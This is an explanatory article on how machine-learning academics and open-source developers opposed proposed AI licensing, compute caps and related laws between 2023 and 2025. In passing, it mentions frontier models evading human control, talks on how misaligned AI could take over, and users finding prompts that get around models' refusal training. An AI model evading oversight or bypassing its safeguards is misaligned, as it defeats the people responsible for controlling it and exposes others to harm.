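# Opposition from Machine Learning Academics and Open-Source Developers to AI Safety Regulation, 2023 to 2025

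## What was the dispute about, and who took part?

Between 2023 and 2025, lawmakers in the United States and Europe considered, and in part adopted, the first rules aimed specifically at developers of the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models. Much of the pressure for these rules, especially in the United States, came from safety advocates, the people and organisations who press for measures against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, including human extinction. Some wanted developers to obtain a government licence before training or releasing certain models, while others wanted legal duties or outright limits starting at a set amount of computation. In California, advocacy groups sponsored Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), which would have imposed safety duties on developers of very large models.

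Many academics in machine learning, the field that produces these models, opposed the proposals. So did many open-source developers, who publish AI software for anyone to use and alter. Safety advocates had spent the preceding years trying, with some success, to interest those academics in catastrophic risk. Most of the dispute was about how the proposals would affect the free publication of trained models.

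### Weights, fine-tuning and training compute

A trained model consists of a small amount of program code and a very large file of numbers called weights, or parameters. During training, the software predicts the next token of a text (a short word or a piece of one), measures the error, and adjusts the weights to reduce it, over trillions of tokens. Anyone who has the finished weights can run and modify the model.

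An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. People in this debate often loosely call such models "open source", even though the developer may withhold the training code and data or attach conditions to use. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes between open weights for noncommercial use, for restricted use and for any use. The usual alternative is for developers to keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send requests to the model. Developers can then watch for misuse and cut customers off. Safety advocates cared so much about release because developers cannot recall weights once they have published them.

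Meta's Llama 2 is a good example from the period. *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a family of models with up to 70 billion parameters, trained on 2 trillion tokens of public text. Meta then fine-tuned the models, or trained them further, to hold a conversation and decline some harmful requests. It published the weights of both the original and fine-tuned versions, so anyone who downloads them can fine-tune them again however they like.

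Several of the proposed rules depended on training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, one operation on decimal numbers. A rule of thumb gives the total:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting what each parameter does for each token. To make a prediction, the software multiplies by the parameter once and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameter afterwards takes about twice as many, so four more. *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?* (2026) credits the approximation to work by Jared Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, and *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes it as a widely used convention. For the largest Llama 2 model:

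6 × (70 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The shortcut is slightly rough. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) counts the operations part by part for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and gets a total 12 percent higher. Meta's hardware records provide another check. Touvron and colleagues report that training the 70-billion-parameter model took 1,720,320 GPU-hours on Nvidia A100s, GPUs being the type of chip used for most AI training. An A100 performs at most about 310 trillion operations a second, so those hours could have supplied up to 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. The formula's result is 44 percent of that maximum, which is plausible because chips in a large cluster rarely run at full speed. The US executive order of October 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10^26 FLOP, about 120 times the formula's result for Llama 2 70B.

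Modifying a model can take far less compute than training it. By the same formula, fine-tuning the 70-billion-parameter model on 20 million tokens, a fair-sized collection of examples, takes 8.4 × 10^18 FLOP, a hundred-thousandth of the original training compute.

### Why university researchers depend on open models

Academic machine learning researchers treated publishing code and models as normal scientific practice long before anyone proposed regulating it. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community, describes a field that expects researchers to promptly release the software behind their published papers. Other scientists need the code to repeat an experiment, and with the weights they can check that the model performs as reported. Conference organisers also encouraged release. In 2019 NeurIPS, one of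 the field's main conferences, expected but did not require code with accepted papers. According to *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020), 74.4 percent of accepted papers had code by the final version, up from fewer than half the year before.

Shevlane also saw a danger in the custom. He wrote that powerful models leave the laboratory "initially treated as scientific knowledge objects rather than hazardous machines". But researchers who tried to act on that worry met resistance from their colleagues. One of his cases is OpenAI's 2019 decision to release its language model GPT-2 in stages, starting with smaller versions. Researchers were therefore disagreeing about restricted release some years before safety advocates took the matter to legislatures.

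The other reason academics are attached to openness is money. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues (2024) examined 650 notable models in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning*. Among the quarter that used the most compute for their time, academic labs made about 65 percent in the early 2010s and about 10 percent in the early 2020s. University groups working alone produced one of the 23 models with more than a billion parameters that appeared in 2022. The trend has since gone further, and for 2025 Stanford HAI counts one notable model from academia and 87 from industry.

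Surveys of individual researchers are consistent with this. *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research* (2023) reports that 87.8 percent of respondents had access to only 9.7 percent of the GPUs in the sample, while 15 people had access to 85.6 percent. In *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions. The typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. Four A100s would need 49 years to supply the GPU-hours Meta used to train its largest Llama 2 model. Most respondents (85 percent) had no budget for cloud computing. Khandelwal and colleagues recruited through Twitter, Slack channels and word of mouth, so the exact percentages are unreliable, but the gap is far too large for sampling to explain.

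Khandelwal and colleagues wrote their paper partly to correct the belief that academics cannot train models, and they found that four A100 GPUs can reproduce a model with one billion parameters in 18 days. But only 17 percent of their respondents trained language or vision models from scratch, all with under a billion parameters, while 70 to 80 percent used their GPUs for tasks such as fine-tuning, running existing models and training small ones. Much of that work starts from weights that a company has published. Google released its language model BERT in 2018, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the number of NeurIPS papers studying BERT and related models more than tripled between 2019 and 2021.

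A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would almost never bind a university lab directly, but it could still damage the lab's work if it led Meta or another company to stop publishing model weights. Academics' dependence on these weights is key to understanding their opposition. Advocates of regulation often replied that their proposals exempted academics, but an exemption did not fully address this dependence.

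### How safety advocates had courted researchers

The safety advocates' central research topic was alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. It had low standing in universities for most of the 2010s. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, said in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that most academics had written it off as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of models, compared the suspicion it drew to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion".

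Vael Gates interviewed 97 researchers in February and March 2022 to learn their views on AI safety. Of these, 92 came from lists of people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, another leading conference. About three quarters had heard of AI safety, and 41 percent had heard of AI alignment. They disagreed about whether the alignment problem was a valid concern. Of the 55 who answered a question about working on it, 13 were potentially interested. That share probably overstates researchers' interest, because Gates asked the question less often of people who had rejected the arguments. Five or six months later, 51 percent said the conversation had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15 percent said it had led them to do something new at work. The interviewees were reporting on themselves and could guess Gates's sympathies, but their answers suggest that researchers would listen to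 the arguments in patient one-to-one conversations.

Gates and Collin Burns then asked 28 randomly selected conference authors to rate introductory readings for *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling?* (2022). The researchers rated each piece on how much they liked it, agreed with it and learned from it. A series by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor, came first. Essays by Ajeya Cotra and Joe Carlsmith, both popular among safety advocates, came near the bottom. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and for authors from their own field, and they disliked philosophical argument and an emphasis on extinction. Readers of the results soon pointed out that Steinhardt's series barely mentions alignment and makes no explicit claim about existential risk, so researchers may have liked it because they had less to accept. Nobody measured whether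 any of the readings changed anyone's mind. The pilot was useful as a guide to tone, and the demand for evidence came up again when the subject was legislation.

Workshops aimed to reach more people. *NeurIPS ML Safety Workshop 2022* (2022) offered $100,000 in prizes, half of it for researchers who explained how their work related to existential risk. The organisers believed it was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference to discuss such risks explicitly, but they expected it to change what participants went on to study only very slightly.

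A more select meeting followed in San Francisco on 27 and 28 February 2023, organised by researchers from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic, Cambridge and New York University. *San Francisco Alignment Workshop* (2023) reports 80 attendees. *Alignment Workshop Talks* lists Cotra and Paul Christiano, who spoke on how misaligned AI could take over. It also lists established academics who presented their own work, including Percy Liang of Stanford, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon and Ellie Pavlick of Brown, a co-author of the survey of academic hardware. Attendees did not necessarily share the organisers' conclusions, but they were no longer treating alignment as a fringe subject. Contact between the academics and safety researchers continued after the first policy disputes, and *NOLA Alignment Workshop 2023* (2023) records 149 participants at a successor meeting in New Orleans that December.

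Until then, safety advocates had mostly asked researchers for attention and for work on safety problems, but some were starting to want more. In December 2022, *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) argued that preventing or delaying the construction of dangerous systems deserved at least consideration alongside efforts to build safer ones. Three months later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model.

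The outreach peaked on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, released a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported more than 350 signatures. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and researchers who wrote the standard textbooks on AI, deep learning and reinforcement learning. Their support made it difficult to maintain that no serious researcher worried about extinction.

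The statement was short, which attracted many signatories but limited what they had agreed to. Its one sentence ranks a risk and includes nothing about licences, compute thresholds or restrictions on open models, so a researcher could sign it in good faith and still oppose every bill that followed.

### The parties and their divisions

No group in the dispute was united. Safety advocates disagreed about whether to slow AI down at all and whether open release was a central danger or a side issue. The best-known split among academics was between the three winners of the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hinton and Bengio signed the extinction statement, but Yann LeCun, a New York University professor who also led AI research at Meta, did not, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) noted.

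The supporters of openness were an equally mixed group. Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness*, published in autumn 2023, calls openness "an antidote, not a poison" and has 1,821 signatures. The signatories include LeCun, Stella Biderman of EleutherAI, a group founded by volunteers that trains open models, and Julien Chaumond of Hugging Face, whose site hosts most open models. Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, known for exposing harms from AI systems already in use, also signed, as did Anjney Midha of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The signatories acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". The security expert Bruce Schneier signed both this statement and the one on extinction, so the two lists do not represent separate camps.

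Among large companies, leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic signed the extinction statement. Meta's leaders did not, and CIO Dive found no signatory from Amazon or Hugging Face. These positions match commercial interests fairly well, since Meta was the largest publisher of open weights and Hugging Face the main site for sharing them, while OpenAI and Anthropic sold access to closed models. This is a reason to examine each company's arguments closely, but it does not show whether they were right. Investors were also divided. Andreessen Horowitz became one of the loudest opponents of regulation, while Jaan Tallinn, an early backer of DeepMind and Anthropic, had co-founded the Future of Life Institute.

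### Timeline

- 27–28 February 2023: Eighty machine learning researchers attend the alignment workshop in San Francisco.
- 22 March 2023: The Future of Life Institute calls for a six-month pause on training the most powerful models.
- 16 May 2023: Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, proposes licences for powerful models to a US Senate committee.
- 30 May 2023: The Center for AI Safety publishes its statement on extinction.
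- July 2023: Meta releases the weights of Llama 2.
- 30 October 2023: President Biden signs an executive order with reporting duties above 10^26 FLOP.
- 7 February 2024: State Senator Scott Wiener introduces SB 1047 in California.
- 29 September 2024: Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- 2 August 2025: The European Union's duties for providers of general-purpose models begin to apply, as DLA Piper's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) records.
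- 29 September 2025: Newsom signs SB 53, a narrower California law centred on transparency.

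## What would licensing AI developers have meant, and why did critics reject it?

On 16 May 2023, two weeks before the extinction statement, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that government intervention would be "critical" to mitigating the risks of increasingly powerful models, as O'Brien reported in *Sam Altman pleads with Congress to regulate ‘increasingly powerful’ A.I. systems* (2023). When Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses how they would regulate AI, Altman said he would start with a new agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. Under his proposal, the agency could also revoke licences and enforce safety standards.

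A licensing regime makes an activity illegal until the government permits it, whereas most laws let a company act first and punish it if it causes harm. The hearing did not settle which models would need a licence. One possible test, mentioned in a summary by the law firm Pillsbury, was whether someone could use the model to create novel biological agents. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, suggested a regulator like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), with developers having to show that a system's benefits outweighed its harms. Senator Lindsey Graham also supported licences.

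Both large companies and safety advocates soon supported licensing. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, list Microsoft, the Future of Life Institute and the youth group Encode Justice among those who proposed it in 2023. This shared support made critics suspicious from the start, because OpenAI and Microsoft would presumably have been among the first to qualify for a licence.

### The fullest version of the proposal

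*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, made the most detailed case for licensing. Seven of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft as an affiliation, and most of the others worked at universities or policy institutes. Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or evading human control. They thought that no model then in use was that dangerous, but that regulators should assume the next generation could be.

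They saw three problems for regulators. One is that developers cannot fully foresee what a model will be able to do. A model's average prediction error falls smoothly as training compute grows, but particular skills, such as some kinds of arithmetic, can appear abruptly. They acknowledged that researchers dispute how real these jumps are. Users also find new abilities after release, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step.

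Safeguards on a released model are also unreliable. Developers can train a model to refuse harmful requests, but users keep finding prompts that get around the training. Requests often look the same whether their purpose is good or bad.

The paper called the last one the proliferation problem. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, but running it cost very little, so many more people could misuse a model than could build one. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of LLaMA, the predecessor of Llama 2, to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, users had posted the weights on several websites. Stanford researchers then spent less than $600 fine-tuning LLaMA on the outputs of an OpenAI model to try to recreate ChatGPT, although their copy fell short of the original.

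Together, these problems mean a developer could release a model with a dangerous ability nobody had noticed, fail to prevent its misuse, and have no way to take the model back. Anderljung and colleagues concluded that regulation had to begin before release.

The 2023 paper "Frontier AI Regulation" proposed three building blocks. Developers, academics and civil society groups would write safety standards and keep revising them. Regulators would learn about development through registration, reporting duties, audits and whistleblower protection. Governments would also need a way to make developers comply. The mildest option was voluntary certification, which the paper described as insufficient by itself. A supervisory authority could go further and fine developers or bar them from the market. The strictest option was to require licences, which could apply to development or deployment.

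A deployment licence would work much like drug approval. The developer would have to show that a finished model met safety standards before offering it widely. A development licence would be needed before training, and could require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment for each new training run. The argument for licensing development was that thieves can steal a model before its release, companies use unreleased models internally, and some models may never be meant for the public. There were precedents in the United States, which requires special certification for experimental aircraft and registration for most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens.

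Anderljung and colleagues wrote that licensing was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities" and that applying it to present-day systems could create excessive burdens. They saw standards and model-testing methods, which barely existed, as more urgent, and did not ask governments to introduce licences immediately. They were more cautious about licensing than Altman had been in the Senate.

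Open-source developers still had good reason to worry. "Frontier AI Regulation" called open release "an important public good" but said it might be prudent to withhold potentially dangerous frontier models until developers could show that release was safe. An appendix considered a compute threshold, with 10^26 FLOP as an example, and noted the loophole that someone could download an open model below the threshold and train it further until it crossed. As a possible remedy, the appendix suggested minimal requirements for openly releasing models trained with one or two orders of magnitude less compute. Two orders of magnitude below 10^26 is 10^24 FLOP, barely more than Meta used for its largest Llama 2 model. This was only one option, but under it the proposed rules could have covered the next generation of open models.

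### Could a government enforce licences?

The month before, the Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) had already criticised the idea in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. They argued that malicious developers would not apply for a licence, so a government would have to catch them. The usual suggestion was to make data centres report customers who used a great deal of computing power. But training a model of any given ability gets cheaper every year, so the authorities would have to monitor ever smaller users in ever more countries.

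Their main example was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developer trained it on 384 Nvidia A100 GPUs for 60 days, and renting one such GPU from Amazon cost between $1.44 and $4.10 an hour:

384 GPUs × 60 days × 24 hours = 552,960 GPU-hours

552,960 × $1.44 ≈ $0.8 million

552,960 × $4.10 ≈ $2.3 million

Kapoor and Narayanan put the cost below $1 million, which requires a price of about $1.81 or less per GPU-hour. That is near the bottom of the range of list prices, but they noted that bulk customers usually pay less than that. The figure covers only GPU rental for the training run, not salaries, data or failed experiments. At the same list prices, the GPU-hours that Meta reported for its largest Llama 2 model would have cost between $2.5 million and $7.1 million.

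A small company could afford to train a good model in 2023, but not necessarily a frontier model, the kind that licences were meant for. GPT-4 may have cost around $100 million. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted that licensing only the most powerful models was "perhaps" more feasible, but argued that it would help for a few years at most. Between 2012 and 2019, the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell by a factor of 44. If language models followed the same path, a $100 million training run would cost about $2.3 million seven years later.

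Carpenter and Ezell noted in 2024 that the computing cost of training a frontier model was rising rapidly, even as more efficient algorithms reduced the cost of development. Industry made nearly all the notable models of 2025, which is consistent with frontier models remaining very expensive. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is therefore strong for any fixed level of ability but weaker for the frontier. If the danger is a particular skill, such as designing a pathogen, licences can only delay the day when many people can afford a model that has it. The delay could still be valuable if governments used it to prepare, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan did not discuss how the delay might be used.

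They also argued that licences would create new risks by concentrating the industry. If thousands of applications run on one model, a single security flaw affects all of them. If many employers screen applicants with the same model, they can all reject the same person. A few companies would decide what chatbots may say and could sway many users' opinions. Licensed companies could also dismiss outside critics as uninformed, making it easier to influence their own regulator.

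### Jeremy Howard's argument

The best-known reply to Anderljung and colleagues came from Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of fast.ai, which teaches machine learning to programmers and develops open-source software. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, dated 10 July 2023, made a broader argument about power. It can be set out in five steps:

1. A general-purpose model is a tool like a computer or a pen. Nobody can guarantee that a person who has the weights will never use them to cause harm.
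2. A developer who must guarantee safety can therefore offer only a restricted service, such as ChatGPT, and has to keep the weights private.
3. People with the weights can do far more than customers of the service. They can fine-tune the model, study how it works and use it to build better models, so their advantage grows.
4. If AI becomes extremely powerful, this advantage becomes a source of power over everyone else. Those without access will try to buy, steal or infiltrate their way to it, and the resulting struggle could destroy the society that the rules were meant to protect.
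5. Governments should therefore regulate how people use models, and should not try to make development safe.

Howard replied to anyone who doubted the fourth step that the concentration of power would be most dangerous if AI progress continued, as supporters of licensing expected. If progress stalled, licences would do limited damage but would also be unnecessary. He proposed instead holding people liable for harmful uses, regulating high-risk applications, and requiring disclosure before anyone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure. He also wanted powerful open models, because he thought most people would use them to create and to protect, and experts everywhere could look for threats.

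Howard's first step is right about open weights, but his second does not follow from what Anderljung and colleagues proposed. Under their scheme, a developer could release a model without additional restrictions if assessors found severe harm extremely unlikely, even after allowing for later modifications. The scheme did not require a guarantee for every model, and only models that failed this test would face limits. Howard's conclusion holds for a dangerous model, because a developer cannot control what people do with its weights.

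The gap described in the third step already existed, because in 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were keeping the weights of their best models private though no law required it. Licences would have made the gap worse only if they stopped open developers from closing it. By Howard's account, the best open models had reached the level of the cheaper commercial ones and were improving rapidly, so it was reasonable to fear that licences would do this.

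The fifth step is the weakest. Howard argued that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model does nothing until somebody uses it. But he also stressed how easily criminals could copy or steal a model's weights, one of the reasons Anderljung and colleagues gave for licensing development. Rules on high-risk applications will not deter a thief who plans an attack. Liability works when the victims survive and the culprit can be found and made to pay, but licensing was meant for harms so serious that remedies afterwards would come too late. The two sides were closer on protecting infrastructure. Howard wanted to secure machines that print DNA, and Anderljung and colleagues wanted DNA suppliers to screen their orders.

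Howard also argued that there was time to wait. He cited a forecast by Ted Sanders of OpenAI and Ari Allyn-Feuer of the drug company GSK, who put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1 percent. After the progress of the past three years, that estimate looks far too low.

Howard's essay began as a "red team" review, a deliberate search for weaknesses. Jade Leung and Markus Anderljung gave him drafts of their paper for this purpose, and their co-author Yonadav Shavit helped him strengthen his criticism. The published version thanks Howard for feedback, though people later argued over whether the paper had provoked him needlessly.

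### Did the paper answer its critics?

Anderljung and colleagues anticipated the most important political objections. In their section on uncertainties, they conceded that licences could centralise power in the licensed companies, that governments could abuse their control over AI, and that industry could capture the regulator, making it serve the companies it was supposed to oversee.

They were candid about the risks of licensing, but their remedies left most of the problem unsolved. Against centralisation they proposed action against abuses of market dominance and public support for wide access to low-risk systems. Competition law might keep prices down, but it would not answer Howard's objection, which was about who would hold the most powerful models. Access to low-risk systems is close to the restricted service he was complaining about. On the abuse of government power they mostly listed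 questions, such as where to place the authority and what checks it would need. They were more specific about regulatory capture. They suggested sensible measures, including independent expertise, a wide range of interest groups in rulemaking, and a waiting period before regulators could take jobs in the industry, but admitted that the government would have to recruit its own experts, on whom these measures depend.

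Kapoor and Narayanan described the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture already under way. The commercial motive was plausible, but it does not easily explain OpenAI's later conduct. In May 2025 Altman returned to the Senate and, alongside Microsoft's president Brad Smith, urged lawmakers to take a hands-off approach, as Lima-Strong reported in *Transcript* (2025). OpenAI would have had little reason to change its mind if it had needed licences to protect its position, or if it had asked for them purely out of concern about safety.

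### Can licences be both unenforceable and a gift to incumbents?

Critics often claimed both that licensing could not be enforced and that it would keep competitors out of the market. At first sight these claims contradict each other, because a rule that nobody can enforce should not keep anyone out.

In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024), Tom Wheeler, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017, recalled overseeing more than three million licences for the use of radio frequencies. Broadcast licences were supposed to promote competition and a diversity of voices, but in his experience they enriched the companies that held them. The FCC also sent out vehicles with direction-finding equipment to track down pirate stations, one of which was a laptop and an ordinary transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. Wheeler expected "pirate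 AI" to develop in the same way from open models.

A university or a start-up with investors would apply for a licence or give up, while a criminal group or a hostile government would ignore the requirement. Licensing could therefore remove the incumbents' legitimate competitors without stopping the people it was meant to stop.

The claims that licensing would protect incumbents and that developers would evade it limit each other, and the balance between them depends on the cost of training. While a frontier model requires $100 million and a large data centre, few developers can train one in secret, so licences would be fairly enforceable and would protect incumbents. Once the same ability costs $1 million, evasion becomes easy, but incumbents no longer have a monopoly on that ability. Critics could reasonably warn of concentration in the early years and evasion later, but not of both at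 full strength for the same model at the same time.

Howard went further and argued that restrictions on training were already impossible to enforce. He wrote that the world's gamers owned more computing power than the AI industry and that volunteers could link their machines over the internet, though he acknowledged that this would be difficult to organise. He concluded that effective control would require surveillance of personal computers. Carpenter and Ezell disagreed about frontier training, which they said uses so much equipment and electricity in large data centres that computing providers may be able to detect it. Evidence from the period favours their view for the largest models, at least in countries that cooperate, but neither argument resolves the case of a government that hosts its own developers.

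### What drug approval suggests about AI

*AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) later tested the comparison with the FDA that Marcus and others had made. The team of lawyers and computer scientists, mainly at Stanford, included Percy Liang, who had presented at the San Francisco alignment workshop, and Deborah Raji, who had signed Mozilla's statement on openness.

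The first difficulty was deciding what a licensing agency would test. A crash test can imitate real accidents because a car has a known use, but a general-purpose model has no single task, so it is hard to say what passing a test would mean. Developers also update their models frequently, and an agency would have to decide which changes require a new licence. The FDA already faces this problem on a smaller scale. By August 2024 it had approved 950 medical devices that use AI, and it was experimenting with plans that let manufacturers make certain updates without applying again.

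Guha and colleagues also worried about competition. They cited a median cost of $1.141 billion to bring a new drug or biological treatment to market, and warned that expensive approval could have a similar effect on AI. The comparison is only suggestive because, as Carpenter and Ezell explain, most of the cost of this kind of regulation comes from the experiments it requires, and nobody knew what equivalent tests for AI would cost. Evidence from licensed professions was mixed, as some studies found that licensing improved the quality of health care and others found that it damaged the wider economy. Guha and colleagues preferred independent audits and both mandatory and voluntary incident reporting, which would inform the government without making it a gatekeeper.

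These critics were less convincing when they argued that developers could evade licensing. To show that small models were catching up with large ones, they cited a company's claim to have matched GPT-2 XL with much less computation. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in 2019, so the example is weak evidence that a small developer could rival the frontier models of 2023.

Carpenter and Ezell, both at Harvard, reached a similar conclusion in a different way. Carpenter is a historian of the FDA. The two had funding from Open Philanthropy, a major supporter of AI safety research. They defined approval regulation as compulsory testing combined with a government veto that depends on the results, then asked what makes it work for drugs.

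Anyone with a model's weights can fine-tune it into something different, whereas a drug is a fixed molecule. Drug regulators know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and can use trials on many patients to estimate how often they occur, but AI regulators would be looking for catastrophes that have never happened. Drug trials are also difficult to hide, because hospitals, funders and statisticians take part in them. Even so, five years after the FDA approved a group of new drugs in 2008, their makers had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to carry out further studies.

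Carpenter and Ezell considered enforcement and the lack of established warning signs for catastrophic risk the greatest obstacles. But they insisted that this was not "an impossibility result". Better tests might be developed, and an industry of a few large companies would be easier to supervise. This last point suggests that the concentration critics feared could help make licensing workable, which is awkward for both sides.

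Carpenter and Ezell also pointed out that drug approval took decades to develop. The US drug law of 1906 let officials inspect products and remove them from sale, but not veto new drugs. The government began reviewing drugs before sale in the 1930s and required proof of effectiveness from 1962. A government could likewise begin with reporting duties for AI and add a veto if it learned what to test for. But they acknowledged that some AI disasters might be too severe to learn from. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 took the gradual approach. It required developers of certain large models to report safety test results to the government, but not to get its approval before release.

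## Why did researchers object to limits based on training compute?

President Biden's executive order used training compute to decide which developers had to report to the government. Other proposals of the time used it to decide which training runs nobody should carry out. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a developer must by law notify officials and run tests. A compute cap is an amount that is illegal to exceed, either at all or without permission.

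People on both sides often used "threshold" both for a cap on training compute and for the level that triggered reporting rules. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) used it for a cap, saying that the pause could apply to training runs "exceeding some threshold". A researcher who first met the idea there could easily take the later reporting rules for a step towards a ban.

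### The call to stop at GPT-4

*Pause Giant AI Experiments*, the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, called for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. It gave no figure for compute, though it endorsed OpenAI's remark that leading developers should at some point agree to limit how fast they increased training compute. The institute later said that training compute was a good proxy for a system's power, but the limit remained unclear because OpenAI had not disclosed how much compute it used to train GPT-4.

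Three weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) turned the idea into a policy proposal. It urged governments to require a comprehensive risk assessment before giving developers access to large amounts of specialised computing power. Governments would monitor data centres, and chips would carry firmware that could alert regulators to unauthorised large training runs. In effect, developers would need a licence to train models above the cap.

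Researchers objected to the letter for different reasons. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, told Reuters in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. She also thought the letter favoured its backers' priorities over harms already happening. The letter had cited a paper she co-wrote. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, she and her co-authors asked instead for rules on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

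Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, objected to slowing research at all. In *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause*, a transcript of their public conversation, LeCun said he favoured regulating products but saw no point in regulating research and development. He compared designing safeguards for human-level AI to designing seat belts before anyone had built a car. Ng thought competing labs would never agree to slow down, leaving only government enforcement, which he thought would be worse. Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023) quotes Ng calling the six-month moratorium "a terrible idea".

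LeCun's distinction between research and products supports his case less than it seems, because in the same conversation he described OpenAI's work on GPT-4 as product development. By his own account, much of the work covered by the letter's proposed pause was not research. He and Ng also relied heavily on the claim that human-level AI was decades away, which has since become much harder to defend. Ng's practical objection has held up better, since no lab paused and no government forced one to.

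Ng said he would support more safety research, transparency, auditing and public funding for basic research. The pause letter had also called for auditing and public funding for technical safety research. The two sides agreed on a fair amount in the spring of 2023, but the proposed halt got nearly all the attention.

### The Gladstone report

A year later, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024) proposed a cap on training compute. The US State Department had commissioned the report from Gladstone AI, a small company run by the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, but the report stated that its views were not those of the US government. Its plan began with interim safeguards such as export controls, then moved to a new US regulatory agency and finally to an international regime (Claims Journal, *Government Commissioned Report*, 2024).

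The report drew attention for recommending that the government outlaw training runs above a certain amount of compute. The agency would choose the limit, and the report gave as an example a level just above what developers had used for GPT-4 and Google's Gemini. In a proposal very hostile to open-source developers, the report also urged the government to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, possibly with prison sentences for offenders.

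Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the limit without some outside shock. He said existing policy set thresholds for extra monitoring and requirements but made no training run illegal. The report's numbers also drew objections from readers who took AI risk seriously. In a reply quoted in *On the Gladstone Report*, Gladstone AI insisted that the figures were only illustrations and that it had said so several times. It had, but a sample limit close to the compute used to train the best existing models was always likely to get the most attention.

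Some safety advocates wanted a fixed cap. *Keep the Future Human*, a later essay, proposes a hard limit on the computation that goes into a neural network, with a worked example that sets the limit at 10^27 FLOP for training. The proposal would prohibit training runs above the limit, so critics could accurately call it a ban.

### Thresholds in American and European law

The executive order of October 2023 set reporting requirements based on training compute but did not cap it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), a company training a model with more than 10^26 operations had to notify the government, report how it protected the model's weights, and share the results of red-team tests. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data.

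Very few organisations could reach the general threshold. Heim and Koessler estimated that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million in rented chips, without staff or experiments. The typical academic in Khandelwal and colleagues' survey could use four GPUs. Four A100s at full speed perform about 1.25 × 10^15 operations a second:

10^26 ÷ (1.25 × 10^15) = 8 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 2,500 years

By July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model above the line.

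In early November 2023, days after President Biden issued his executive order on AI, a group of investors and researchers, including Yann LeCun and Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz, wrote to him to warn that the order could restrict open-source AI. They argued that it defined the models it covered too broadly and would burden small companies with requirements suited to the largest.

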